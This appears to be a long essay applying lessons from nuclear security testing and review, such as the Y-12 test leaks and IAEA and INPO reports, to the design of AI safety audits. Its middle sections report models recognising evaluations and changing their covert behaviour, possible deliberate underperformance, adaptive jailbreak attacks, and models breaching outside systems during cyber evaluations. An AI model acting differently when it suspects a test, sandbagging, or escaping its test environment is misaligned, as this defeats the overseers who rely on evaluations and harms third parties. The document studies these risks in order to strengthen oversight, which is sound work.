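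On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 plant defended it against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for help from the inspector general of the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the plant. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The inspectors called the results "tainted" and said nobody should rely on them.

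The simulations may have been wrong, so the guards' victory does not prove that the preview helped them. The two guards who saw the scenarios denied that this had affected what they did or told others. But after the preview, nobody could find out how the force would have performed without it.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s, involving several contractors. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target and whether to expect a diversion, swapped in the best guards, and kept six or seven extra guards armed and on standby. They also said some guards had disabled the laser equipment, for example by covering its sensors with tape or mud, so that they could not be "killed".

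The inspectors considered this testimony "credible and compelling" but found no documents that confirmed or refuted it. Two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything. They said that training and the tests both focused on the site's most vulnerable areas, so a guard might mistake the overlap for a tip-off. That could explain some of the accounts, but not the one about mud on a sensor.

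Cheating was easy because Wackenhut, the security contractor, helped plan the tests and also supplied the guards who took them. The department set part of Wackenhut's fee using an evaluation of its performance. The inspectors recommended that the department reconsider whether one contractor should both help plan the tests and supply the guards.

Friedman (2012), in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, reported that another test leaked at Y-12 in August 2012, during an inspection that followed a break-in there. According to the news story *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". They told investigators that they had not noticed the heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test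 Key".

If defenders know the scenario in advance, a test measures how well they prepared for it. That preparation has some value, but they won't know a real attacker's plan beforehand. The draft IAEA guidance says that the people being tested should not know the scenario, and that the response force should be the normal shift rather than a selected team. An AI developer could break both rules unintentionally, for instance by putting its best engineers on call for the week of a test.

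### What AI assessors can test

Red-teaming a model's safeguards, for example by trying to get its help with a weapon, is the closest AI equivalent of a force-on-force exercise. An assessor who only reruns the developer's own tests is like an NRC inspector observing an exercise that the operator runs. The Frontier Model Forum says that rerunning tests often reveals mistakes in the original test or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. But it won't reveal a weakness to an attack the developer never tried.

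The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a safeguard. This measure is a little like the delay time of a nuclear barrier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, but that the effort required varied enormously. For two models released six months apart, finding a method that worked across a range of harmful biological requests took about 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. These times are much more informative than a record that both models failed, although 7 hours is not long for a determined attacker.

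Intrusion tests cover the company's own security, including its model weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already give confidential access to penetration testers, specialists hired to break into their networks. The test should match a named attacker. A team that can imitate only a criminal gang (level 3 on RAND's scale) cannot show that the weights are safe from a leading state agency. Insiders need a separate test. For example, an assessor could use an ordinary engineer's account to try to copy a decoy file and see whether anyone notices. A company that tested only against Anthropic's narrowed ASL-3 standard might never run an insider test.

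Government institutes also test capabilities, such as how well a model can find flaws in software. These tests measure what a criminal could do with the model, not how well its safeguards work. They are closer to estimating how strong a nuclear site's attackers might be. A developer can use the results to decide how strong its safeguards should be, but must then test the safeguards separately.

An AI assessor can open an ordinary account and test the safeguards of a public AI product without telling the developer. This is an advantage over the NRC, which cannot safely stage a surprise armed attack on a working reactor.

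### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It could undermine any behavioral test, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass and then misbehave in real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated audit. It may have suspected a test in others without saying so.

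A model noticing a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found evidence that it does. Models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to mention a test, and more when the researchers removed such mentions. Developers have since replaced all these models with more capable ones, which are probably better at spotting tests.

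The comparison with the Y-12 guards is useful but limited. The guards always knew they were in an exercise because they wore laser equipment, and somebody leaked the content of the test to them. A model usually has no informant and infers that it is in a test from clues such as an implausible company name. The guards also had an obvious motive, while a model may behave differently simply because its training included many similar tests. A model might also fail on purpose to hide a dangerous ability, whereas guards gain nothing by looking weaker than they are.

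Evaluation awareness therefore does little harm to tests of how well a model can perform, as long as the model is trying, but serious harm to tests of how it normally behaves, such as whether it would sabotage its user's work. Assessors have some remedies that were not available at Y-12. They can read the model's reasoning, build test cases from real conversations, or dampen the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and see what changes. When Anthropic dampened this activity in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. No remedy is complete, so an assessor should report how often the model appeared to notice the test.

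### What a few clean trials can show

Even an honest test says little if nobody repeats it. Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time someone attacks it. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a safeguard passes all three of its trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63 per cent. The safeguard could therefore still fail more often than it works.

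| Trials with no failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A power plant that passes a single exercise is in the first row. The exercise may have taught the guards a lot, but it is almost worthless as statistical evidence. The combined results for all plants provide better evidence. Two ineffective exercises out of 33 is a failure rate of 6 per cent, with an upper bound of about 18 per cent if the exercises were independent and equally difficult. But that is an average over many sites, and the failure rate at the one an attacker chooses could be higher.

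Cost is the main obstacle at nuclear sites. Live tests at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each in 2003, so 59 of them would have cost about $3 million to $5 million. Component tests are much cheaper. A site could show with 95 per cent confidence that a sensor detects at least 90 per cent of intruders by testing it 29 times without a miss. Tests of AI safeguards also cost little to repeat, but an assessor learns little from sending the same request 59 times, so the trials have to differ in ways that could affect whether the safeguards work.

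Even these bounds are optimistic when the attacker can adapt. The formula treats real attacks and test attacks as random draws from the same pool, but a real attacker looks for the weakest point and learns from each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports new attacks designed against 12 published defences for language models. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

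An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a safeguard passes 59 trials and its true failure rate is 5 per cent, right at the bound. Someone with 50 independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A team attacking a nuclear plant usually gets one attempt, but a person attacking a chatbot may get thousands, unless the developer notices and closes the account. A test of AI safeguards should therefore include the developer's monitoring and let the attackers continue until they succeed, get caught or reach an agreed limit on hours.

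### When the test does the damage

Force-on-force exercises are dangerous enough to need elaborate precautions. The attackers and defenders use simulated weapons and explosives, controllers supervise the exercise, and real guards stay on duty in case of an actual attack. AI evaluations can look harmless by comparison because they run entirely on computers.

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under evaluation had entered outside companies' systems. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests described in two of the three developers' disclosures. OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that July.

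The basic problem was keeping the model inside the test. To measure hacking ability, testers tell a model to attack something, so they have to make sure it can reach only the intended target. Evaluation awareness might make a mistake worse, because a model that assumes everything it encounters is part of the test has less reason to stop when it reaches a real company. The outside companies, unlike the developers, had never agreed to take part.

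Another risk is that several developers may depend on the same evaluator, because specialist evaluators are scarce. Irregular, for example, had a role in two of the disclosures. A flaw in a shared evaluator's test environment could affect all of those developers at once. Developers and evaluators should have a third party check the environment before they put a capable model in it.

### What to settle before the test

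Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to argue about afterwards. Before a test begins, the assessor and the developer should agree in writing on:

- the claim under test and the attacker it assumes, such as "a criminal gang cannot copy the weights";
- the exact versions of the model and its safeguards, and which later changes would make the result out of date;
- who writes the scenarios, who can read them and when, with the defenders excluded;
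- who will be on duty, which should be the normal staff with the normal settings;
- the number of trials, and the time and access that the attackers get;
- what counts as a failure, a partial failure or an invalid trial;
- how the assessor will look for evaluation awareness, and how much of it would make the result inconclusive;
- which systems the test may touch, who has checked that the model cannot reach anything else, and who is watching live with the power to stop it;
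- who will warn outside companies, and how quickly, if the test affects them.

The definition of failure is the one people will most want to revise later. After a bad result, a developer has a strong incentive to call the attack unrealistic or the trial an anomaly, and sometimes it will be right. In an NRC-run exercise, the operator can object to an unrealistic scenario in the weeks between the two visits, before the result is known. AI developers should also be able to object to a scenario, but only before the test begins.

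If the developer fails and fixes the problem, the assessor should repeat the original attack to check the repair. The assessor should then try new attacks that the developer has not seen, because the developer will already know the original scenario.

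## Deciding what to publish and what to keep confidential

People need to know exactly what went wrong in a test to repair a weakness, but the same details could help someone exploit it. An assessor therefore has to decide who can read which parts of the results. In nuclear peer review, the host government makes most of these decisions.

### Who owns the report of a nuclear review

Under the IAEA's guidelines, the host gets one copy of the IPPAS report and the agency keeps another for later work with that country. The agency classifies the report as "highly confidential", restricts it to staff who need to read it, and needs the host's express permission to share it with anyone else. Reviewers sign a confidentiality undertaking and must destroy, delete or return any sensitive information at the end of the mission. The host can publish its copy, share it with the relevant ministries or keep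 it confidential. Neighbouring countries have no right to see it, even though fallout from a sabotaged reactor could reach them.

The public gets a press release, which the host helps to write. Bayer, who has been a reviewer, a team leader and the coordinator of Australia's own missions, writes in *IPPAS Missions* that working out the joint media statement with the IAEA "can be the most stressful part of the whole mission" for the host's coordinator. The statement comes out when the mission ends, about two months before the host receives the final report. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published *CNSC welcomes positive results of IAEA nuclear security review mission in Canada* (2015) while it was still waiting for the final report.

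Bayer also advises reviewers to accept what the host tells them at face value, because a mission is not an inspection. This is sensible when the host wants advice, but it makes the press release weak evidence for anyone else. Journalists can easily present it as a certificate, as they did after the Pakistan mission. AMSJ similarly titled an article *Australia’s nuclear security gets top marks from international agency*, although IPPAS teams don't award marks.

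### Attackers and frank conversations

Governments have two main reasons to keep these reports confidential. Some details, such as the location of a camera blind spot, would help an attacker. Hosts also speak more freely when they don't expect their admissions to be published.

A 2023 remark by Bernard Stauffer, a section head at the Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate, bears on the second reason. He said a country should see a mission as a chance to challenge its own system, "but not as a grading", according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. Switzerland was about to host a follow-up mission, and he expected advice on areas where its work was unfinished. An official who expects a grade has a reason to steer reviewers away from unfinished work. Finland's regulator, which has hosted three missions, told the IAEA that the confidential exchange with foreign experts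 was a key benefit "not available elsewhere".

Hosts would plausibly say less if they expected publication, but this is the opinion of people who like the system, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

Security and embarrassment are both reasons to keep findings confidential, but they call for different remedies. An editor can black out the position of a camera, which no longer needs to be secret once someone moves the camera. An admission that managers ignored a warning for two years may be of no use to an attacker, but it could end a career. Redaction doesn't help much with such an admission, because the public has most reason to read the embarrassing part.

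### Reports that governments chose to publish

Some host countries have published their mission reports with parts removed. Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, posted the report from the country's 2013 mission as "a measure of transparency" and noted that Canada, Hungary and the Netherlands had posted theirs.

The blanks in the IAEA's report on Australia cover the names of several buildings, the numbers of patrol vehicles, cameras and backup power sources, and most of a passage about the perimeter. The report still describes the outer fence, presumably because anyone can see it from the road. The fence was at least 2.4 metres of chain link topped with barbed wire.

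Much of the criticism remained in the published version. The reviewers wrote that Australia had issued no regulations for the security of nuclear material, that it had no security requirements for radioactive waste, and that some routes into the site were much better protected than others. They also found no objective way of checking how effective the guards were, and suggested independent verification. ASNO's own summary gives the number of findings and the team's conclusion that Australian nuclear security had long been of a high standard, but it mentions none of these criticisms.

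Australia makes the IAEA's recommendations a licence condition for every nuclear facility, so the missing regulations are less worrying than they sound. But a citizen who read only the summary would not have known to ask about the missing regulations.

Redactions can obscure what reviewers concluded. In one sentence, the reviewers wrote that an electric fence appeared to be in very good condition, but the next line or more is redacted and could contain praise or a serious reservation. Because the findings are numbered and ASNO published the totals, readers can at least check whether an entire finding has been removed. AI assessors could easily number their findings and publish the totals too.

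Publication is also safer once the problems a mission found have been fixed. By September 2016, almost three years after the mission, ASNO reported that Australia had dealt with most of the findings about the facility. Canada released its report sooner, less than six months after its 2015 mission. It had promised only a summary, but the regulator's staff proposed publishing the report with "minor redaction of sensitive information" (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2016)). The CNSC thanked the plant operators, whose cooperation had made publication possible. The published report included a recommendation about the CNSC's own resources.

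Australia invited reviewers again in 2017 and published that report too, so publication did not deter the government. It is harder to know whether staff at the site became more guarded. The countries that publish may also be those with the least to hide, since a government that receives an embarrassing report can keep it confidential.

### Sharing the lessons without the source

The IAEA's Good Practices Database, set up in 2016, lets countries learn from one another's reviews without reading the reports. If the host country agrees, the IAEA adds practices that impressed a review team. Only officials designated by their governments can use the database, which had 532 entries in 2023. The IAEA took the 100 practices it published that year from this database, and editors removed sensitive information about particular countries before publication.

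Removing a country's name from a finding doesn't always hide which country it describes. One of the 100 practices is the use of "flapsheets", short instructions that save police officers from having to "trawl through larger documents" in an emergency. Almost the same words appear in Australia's published report. This did no harm because Australia had already released the text. But an AI evaluator who publishes anonymous findings should expect readers to compare them with other public material, including system cards and job advertisements.

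A larger limitation is that the database contains only successes. A plant manager can look up what impressed reviewers abroad, but not the mistakes they keep finding, which would probably be more useful to know. A shared list of common weaknesses at AI developers could avoid this limitation, but there are so few leading developers that readers might often guess which company an entry described.

The NRC publishes the covering letter for a security inspection but withholds the report. It grades inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness. If a security finding is worse than green, the NRC announces this without describing the problem or giving its exact colour. Local residents and investors therefore learn that a particular plant has a security problem without the NRC revealing much about how to exploit it.

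If a finding's severity grade determines whether it triggers an announcement, the grading must be honest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its lowest severity grade even to the findings from recent ineffective mock-attack exercises, so none of them would have triggered an announcement.

### Grades that only the industry sees

The nuclear industry's strongest model of confidential review deals with safety rather than security. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO sends a team that includes staff from other plants to each plant roughly every two years. It then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the report or the grade.

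The chief executives of the other utilities do learn the grade, because INPO presents the results at a closed annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face a room full of people who know the grade and understand what it means. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own, also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

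Peer pressure can be slow, though. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but it did so in private, so people who lived nearby had no way of knowing what it had found. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president sent the owner's board a damning assessment early in 1988, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO's pressure worked only after the regulator had shut the plant.

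### Do AI developers share one another's fate?

A utility has good reasons to care how well other companies run their nuclear plants. The accident at Three Mile Island brought new rules and costs for every operator. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Most utilities also had regional monopolies when INPO began, so they couldn't gain from another company's accident by taking its customers.

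AI developers have some of this shared exposure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model, so a government alarmed by one company's model may also restrict another's.

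But AI developers do not have to pay for one another's accidents through a common fund, and their customers can switch suppliers quickly. A developer could gain business from a rival's disaster, at least until new rules arrived. Confidential grades shared among AI chief executives might still embarrass the worst performer, but embarrassment would have to be the main pressure to improve. Governments could strengthen the incentive by making developers pool part of their liability, or insurers could ask to see the grades before offering cover. Without such measures, INPO's success is weak evidence that confidential grades would improve AI developers.

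### What AI assessors publish

FLI does almost the reverse of the IAEA. It publishes the grading sheets with the evidence on each company, along with the 34-question survey it sends to companies. Five of the nine companies answered the survey for the July 2026 edition. FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only the averages. Readers can therefore check whether FLI has misread a company's policy, but not whether the seven reviewers agreed.

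FLI can be this open because it works mainly from public documents. Assessors who work inside a company have more confidential information to protect, and they usually give something up in return for access.

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five models that it identified only by colours. Readers learned roughly what current models could do, but customers couldn't tell which one to avoid. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart published reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute does not publish everything it finds, and it has good reasons to withhold some of its work, for example on biological weapons. As a result, outsiders can't distinguish a test with reassuring results from a test that never took place.

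Developers may also have a say over the text. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the report before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because it lets readers know that the company had a veto, even though they can't tell what the review changed.

A right to correct mistakes is different from a right to approve the report. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points in an audit. The auditor would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. This seems the right limit on a company's role. A developer may well know that an auditor tested an old version of a safeguard, and the auditor should want to hear about it, but the developer's press office has no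 comparable expertise on whether the report should say "developing" instead of "weak".

The same paper proposes that the full audit report go to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a standardised summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. Any summary the company published would include a statement from the auditor that it was fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions. In the full report, auditors would have to list what they had excluded and why, including any refusal of access.

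AI assessors have to keep some material secret from the company they are assessing. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, much as the guards at Y-12 watched simulations of the attacks they would face. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest putting marker text in the tests so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on them. Answer keys for tests of biological risks may be dangerous to publish.

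### What goes wrong at each extreme

Confidentiality makes it easy to hide failures, sometimes even from people who would act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's examiners had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors and most investors didn't know, because American law keeps bank examinations confidential. The Federal Reserve revealed the number in its review the following month.

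Publishing the number might have started a run on a bank that could still have recovered, which was a reasonable argument for keeping it secret. This argument is much weaker for AI developers, because losing customers reduces an AI company's revenue but doesn't make its remaining safeguards fail.

Publishing an assessment in full has worse effects than embarrassing the company. A report that explains how an assessor copied a company's model weights gives attackers instructions they can use until the company fixes the weakness, which could take months. Staff who expect their words to be published will say less or bring a lawyer. Assessors may also become more cautious. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a critical but honest report, and they recommend carefully limited legal protection for auditors. Without it,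 an auditor might soften the public report or refuse the riskiest clients.

A report can be published in part rather than released or withheld as a whole, because most of what outsiders need to know is of little use to a thief. For example, they need to know whether anyone checked the insider controls and whether the company has fixed any problems found.

### A tiered scheme

An audit of an AI developer could divide its results like this:

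| Information | Who gets it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor, the dates, the systems and sites examined, and any access refused | The public | Canada's review named sites; financial auditors disclose serious limits on what they could examine |
| The standard and the level of assurance | The public | Routine in financial audits |
| The verdict, any reservations, and the changes that would make it out of date | The public | Verdicts and reservations are routine in financial audits; the last part is largely new |
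| The number of open findings, by severity and age | The public | US inspectors general report recommendations that agencies have not carried out |
| The text of the findings, without dangerous details | The public, after a repair or a fixed delay | Australia's and Canada's published reviews; disclosure of software flaws |
| The full report and evidence | The board, the chief executive and the regulator | Bank examinations |

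Nobody appears to have combined all of these for an AI developer, but few of the parts are new. Cloud companies already let customers read a detailed auditor's report on their security controls, known as SOC 2, under a confidentiality agreement, and anyone can read a shorter version, SOC 3. AI developers could offer insurers and large customers a similar middle tier.

The number of open findings would be the most useful addition to the public summary that Brundage and colleagues propose, but it is also the easiest part to misuse. Bayer calls comparisons of such numbers between countries "rather meaningless", partly because reviewers find more when a host is more open. Ranking AI developers by these numbers would penalize those that are frank with reviewers.

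A count of findings is more informative when readers follow one company over time. If an auditor reported a serious weakness in 2026 and it is still unfixed in 2028, the company's openness about it in 2026 doesn't excuse the delay, so the age of each finding matters more than the total. The auditor should rate each finding's severity by its likely consequences. Bayer has suggested that IPPAS teams assign priorities too, since some of their suggestions may matter more than some of their recommendations.

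Delayed publication needs a deadline, or a company could keep a finding secret by never fixing it. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw. Weaknesses in a data centre may take longer to repair, so the assessor could agree to an extension, but should then disclose the extension in the public summary.

The developer should not have the last word on redactions. Before the work starts, the developer and the auditor could agree on what counts as a dangerous detail or a trade secret. The auditor could then label each redaction with its category and say whether the removed text contains a finding. This would have settled the question about Australia's electric fence.

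Sending the full report to a regulator can also expose it to requests under freedom of information law. INPO shared safety reports with the NRC in confidence, and a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. A law that required AI audits would need its own provision to keep reports confidential, because companies would no longer be sharing them voluntarily.

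Invited peer reviewers should not have to publish a verdict. If a developer asks security staff from other firms to criticise its defences, the public needs to know only that the review took place, who took part and what they covered. Stauffer distinguishes a challenge from a grading, and this kind of review should remain a challenge. The developer has to respect that distinction too. If it advertises the review as proof that its models are secure, the reviewers should be free to publish a summary of their findings.

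## Making sure findings are acted on

The host country decides whether and how to act on the reviewers' findings. The IAEA cannot penalise a government that ignores an IPPAS report, and few outsiders would know, because the report is usually confidential. The agency can offer a second visit and help the government plan its response. Publishers of rankings can try to embarrass a government that does nothing.

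### Second visits and national plans

A 2011 mission to the United Kingdom visited the Sellafield nuclear site and the port of Barrow. A team returned in February 2016 to review what the British had done about the advice, according to Daily Energy Insider. Lithuania had its follow-up in 2002, three years after its first mission, the IAEA says. A team also returned to Switzerland to check on the findings of a 2018 mission and reported "significant progress", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

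The IAEA does not appear to publish a closure rate for IPPAS, meaning the share of findings that reviewers accept as dealt with. "Significant progress" could mean that the Swiss had dealt with nine findings out of ten, or with half of them. The public account of a repeat mission to Finland is no more exact. World Nuclear News' *Finland has reinforced its nuclear security regime, says IAEA* reports the team's conclusion that the country had further strengthened its capabilities.

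The IAEA does publish figures on how many findings have been closed for its reviews of nuclear safety regulation. A team that returned to the UK in January 2024 closed 19 of the 24 recommendations and 10 of the 19 suggestions from 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. The British government published its response to the IAEA's *Nuclear and radiological safety* (2024). In Canada, reviewers closed 12 of 20 items over roughly the same period, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission reports. An open finding isn't always dangerous, since some of the open Canadian items concern parts of the IAEA's standards that Canadian law doesn't explicitly mention.

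The visiting team decides what counts as closed, which makes these figures more reliable than a host's own statement. There is no obvious security reason to withhold them for IPPAS. But a follow-up happens only when the host asks for one, so a published rate would come mostly from countries that expected to do well.

Between visits, the IAEA encourages countries to put findings into an Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plan. The country first assesses itself using IAEA questionnaires, then agrees which national bodies will do what and by when. The latest version of the plan adds performance indicators. Deura and Martin Rodriguez write in *Needs Assessment Comes First*, a 2024 IAEA article, that findings from IPPAS and similar missions feed into the plan.

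Countries were carrying out 111 of these plans at the time: 48 in Africa, 26 in Asia and the Pacific, 19 in Europe, and 18 in Latin America and the Caribbean. None were for the United States, which has one of the two largest stockpiles of weapons-usable material. The IAEA uses the plans to guide its fundraising, so a country that wants equipment or training has a reason to keep its plan current, but rich countries have less reason to do so.

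### Does a ranking change what governments do?

Pakistan is probably the strongest example in the NTI Index's favor. NTI's *Progress on Global Nuclear Security Has Slowed Significantly* (2020) ranked it the most improved of the countries with weapons-usable material. It had adopted new rules on physical protection and cybersecurity and improved its measures against insider threats. Its gain on regulation was the second largest since 2012.

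But Pakistan's regulator might have issued those rules anyway, to match IAEA guidance or to reassure foreign governments, in which case NTI recorded the change without causing it. Governments rarely say publicly that they wrote a regulation because of a think tank, so there is little direct testimony.

NTI's own account of the wider trend counts somewhat against the Index as a cause of countries' improvements. In 2020, NTI reported that fewer countries were improving their scores and suggested that attention had waned after the Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016. The Index continued after that, so if governments had been acting mainly to climb the ranking, the end of the summits should have mattered less. But progress may also have slowed because countries had already made the easy improvements, whatever their motive.

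According to NTI, the median score of the countries with material fell by 2.5 points in 2023, the first fall in the Index's history. Eight of these countries, including Pakistan, had increased their stockpiles. Eleven scored lower on international assurances, and only Belarus and the UK improved on that indicator, by hosting peer reviews. Some scores may have fallen without any decision by the country, because an IPPAS mission earned fewer points once it was more than five years old. The risk environment also worsened in 12 of the 22 countries, largely because of political instability and illicit activity by armed groups and other non-state actors, which a nuclear regulator can do little about.

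Better evidence comes from outside the nuclear field. In *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue that publishers of rankings gain influence partly by framing an issue, and that repeated comparison plays on governments' concern for their reputation. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found that governments changed their regulations in response to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm. India, for example, set several agencies to work on improving its position. In a survey experiment, the ranking also affected how professional investors saw opportunities in different countries.

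According to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, several of the agencies that led governments' efforts to improve their rankings later pursued deeper reforms that the index didn't measure.

This shows that a ranking can move governments, though the World Bank had an advantage over NTI because investors read its index and could take their money elsewhere. Companies don't relocate factories because a country scored badly on insider threats. An influential index can also be inaccurate. Doshi and colleagues note that questions about the World Bank's index lingered even as governments responded to it. The World Bank ended the index in 2021, after investigators found irregular changes to the data for several countries, including China.

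NTI could test its influence by tracking how quickly countries adopt the rules on regular security tests that now earn extra credit in its Index. If countries adopt them faster than they did before the rules earned credit, and faster than similar rules that earn no points, the Index is a likely cause. The publisher of an AI scorecard could run the same check whenever it adds an indicator.

### What became of FLI's recommendations

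The Future of Life Institute gave each AI company a list of recommendations in December 2025. Seven months later it published new lists, so readers can see what happened to some of the earlier recommendations.

| Recommendation in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta should complete FLI's survey | Meta completed it |
| Anthropic should replace qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones | FLI repeated the recommendation |
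| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud should establish and publicise whistleblower policies | FLI repeated it for all three |
| OpenAI should do more to prevent AI-related psychosis and suicide, and be less adversarial towards alleged victims | FLI left it off OpenAI's new list |

The one clear success was also the item that required the least work, since answering a survey takes a few people a few days. Meta started answering, but xAI stopped, so the number of companies that responded stayed at five.

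The missing OpenAI item is more worrying. In the introduction to its July edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that wrongful-death suits against AI companies have multiplied, so the problem had not gone away. FLI did add an indicator on how companies respond to serious incidents, and it may have wanted room for other advice. But its table of recommendations has no column for the status of earlier ones, so a recommendation can disappear from the next edition without the company having acted on it.

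Anthropic's case is different because the company disagrees with the advice. It wrote in its 2026 safety framework that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. An assessor should record this as a refusal with reasons, separately from advice that a company has accepted but not yet acted on.

### The withdrawn pledge to pause

FLI's July edition also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause if they approached certain danger limits. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic's case is the best documented.

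Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited RAND, which describes the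 highest of its own security levels as "currently not possible".

The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's new promises to delay are conditional. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race where one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and when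 people had most reason to worry.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy would already have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. They also mention Anthropic's argument that the pledge gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. On balance, they prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep, though they worry that other developers will copy the withdrawal without adding anything in return.

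Many people had taken the promise more literally. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One reader replied to his post that on more than a dozen occasions, Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Assessors can avoid this confusion by reading the footnotes and scoring a pledge by the least it requires.

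FLI told Anthropic to reverse the change. By July, however, FLI's grade for Anthropic's safety framework had risen from C+ to B−, and nobody could tell from the grade that the company had dropped its best-known promise. The panel had changed slightly, and the new policy made real additions, including a public report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

### Whether developers take any notice

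Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked what leading developers did about catastrophic risk. In 2025, he wrote in the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter that xAI's new safety framework was "dreadful" and that xAI hadn't replied to his criticism. He last updated the site that September, according to FLI. He may have stopped for many reasons, and one company's failure to reply is weak evidence. Still, his experience is consistent with how many recommendations FLI has had to repeat.

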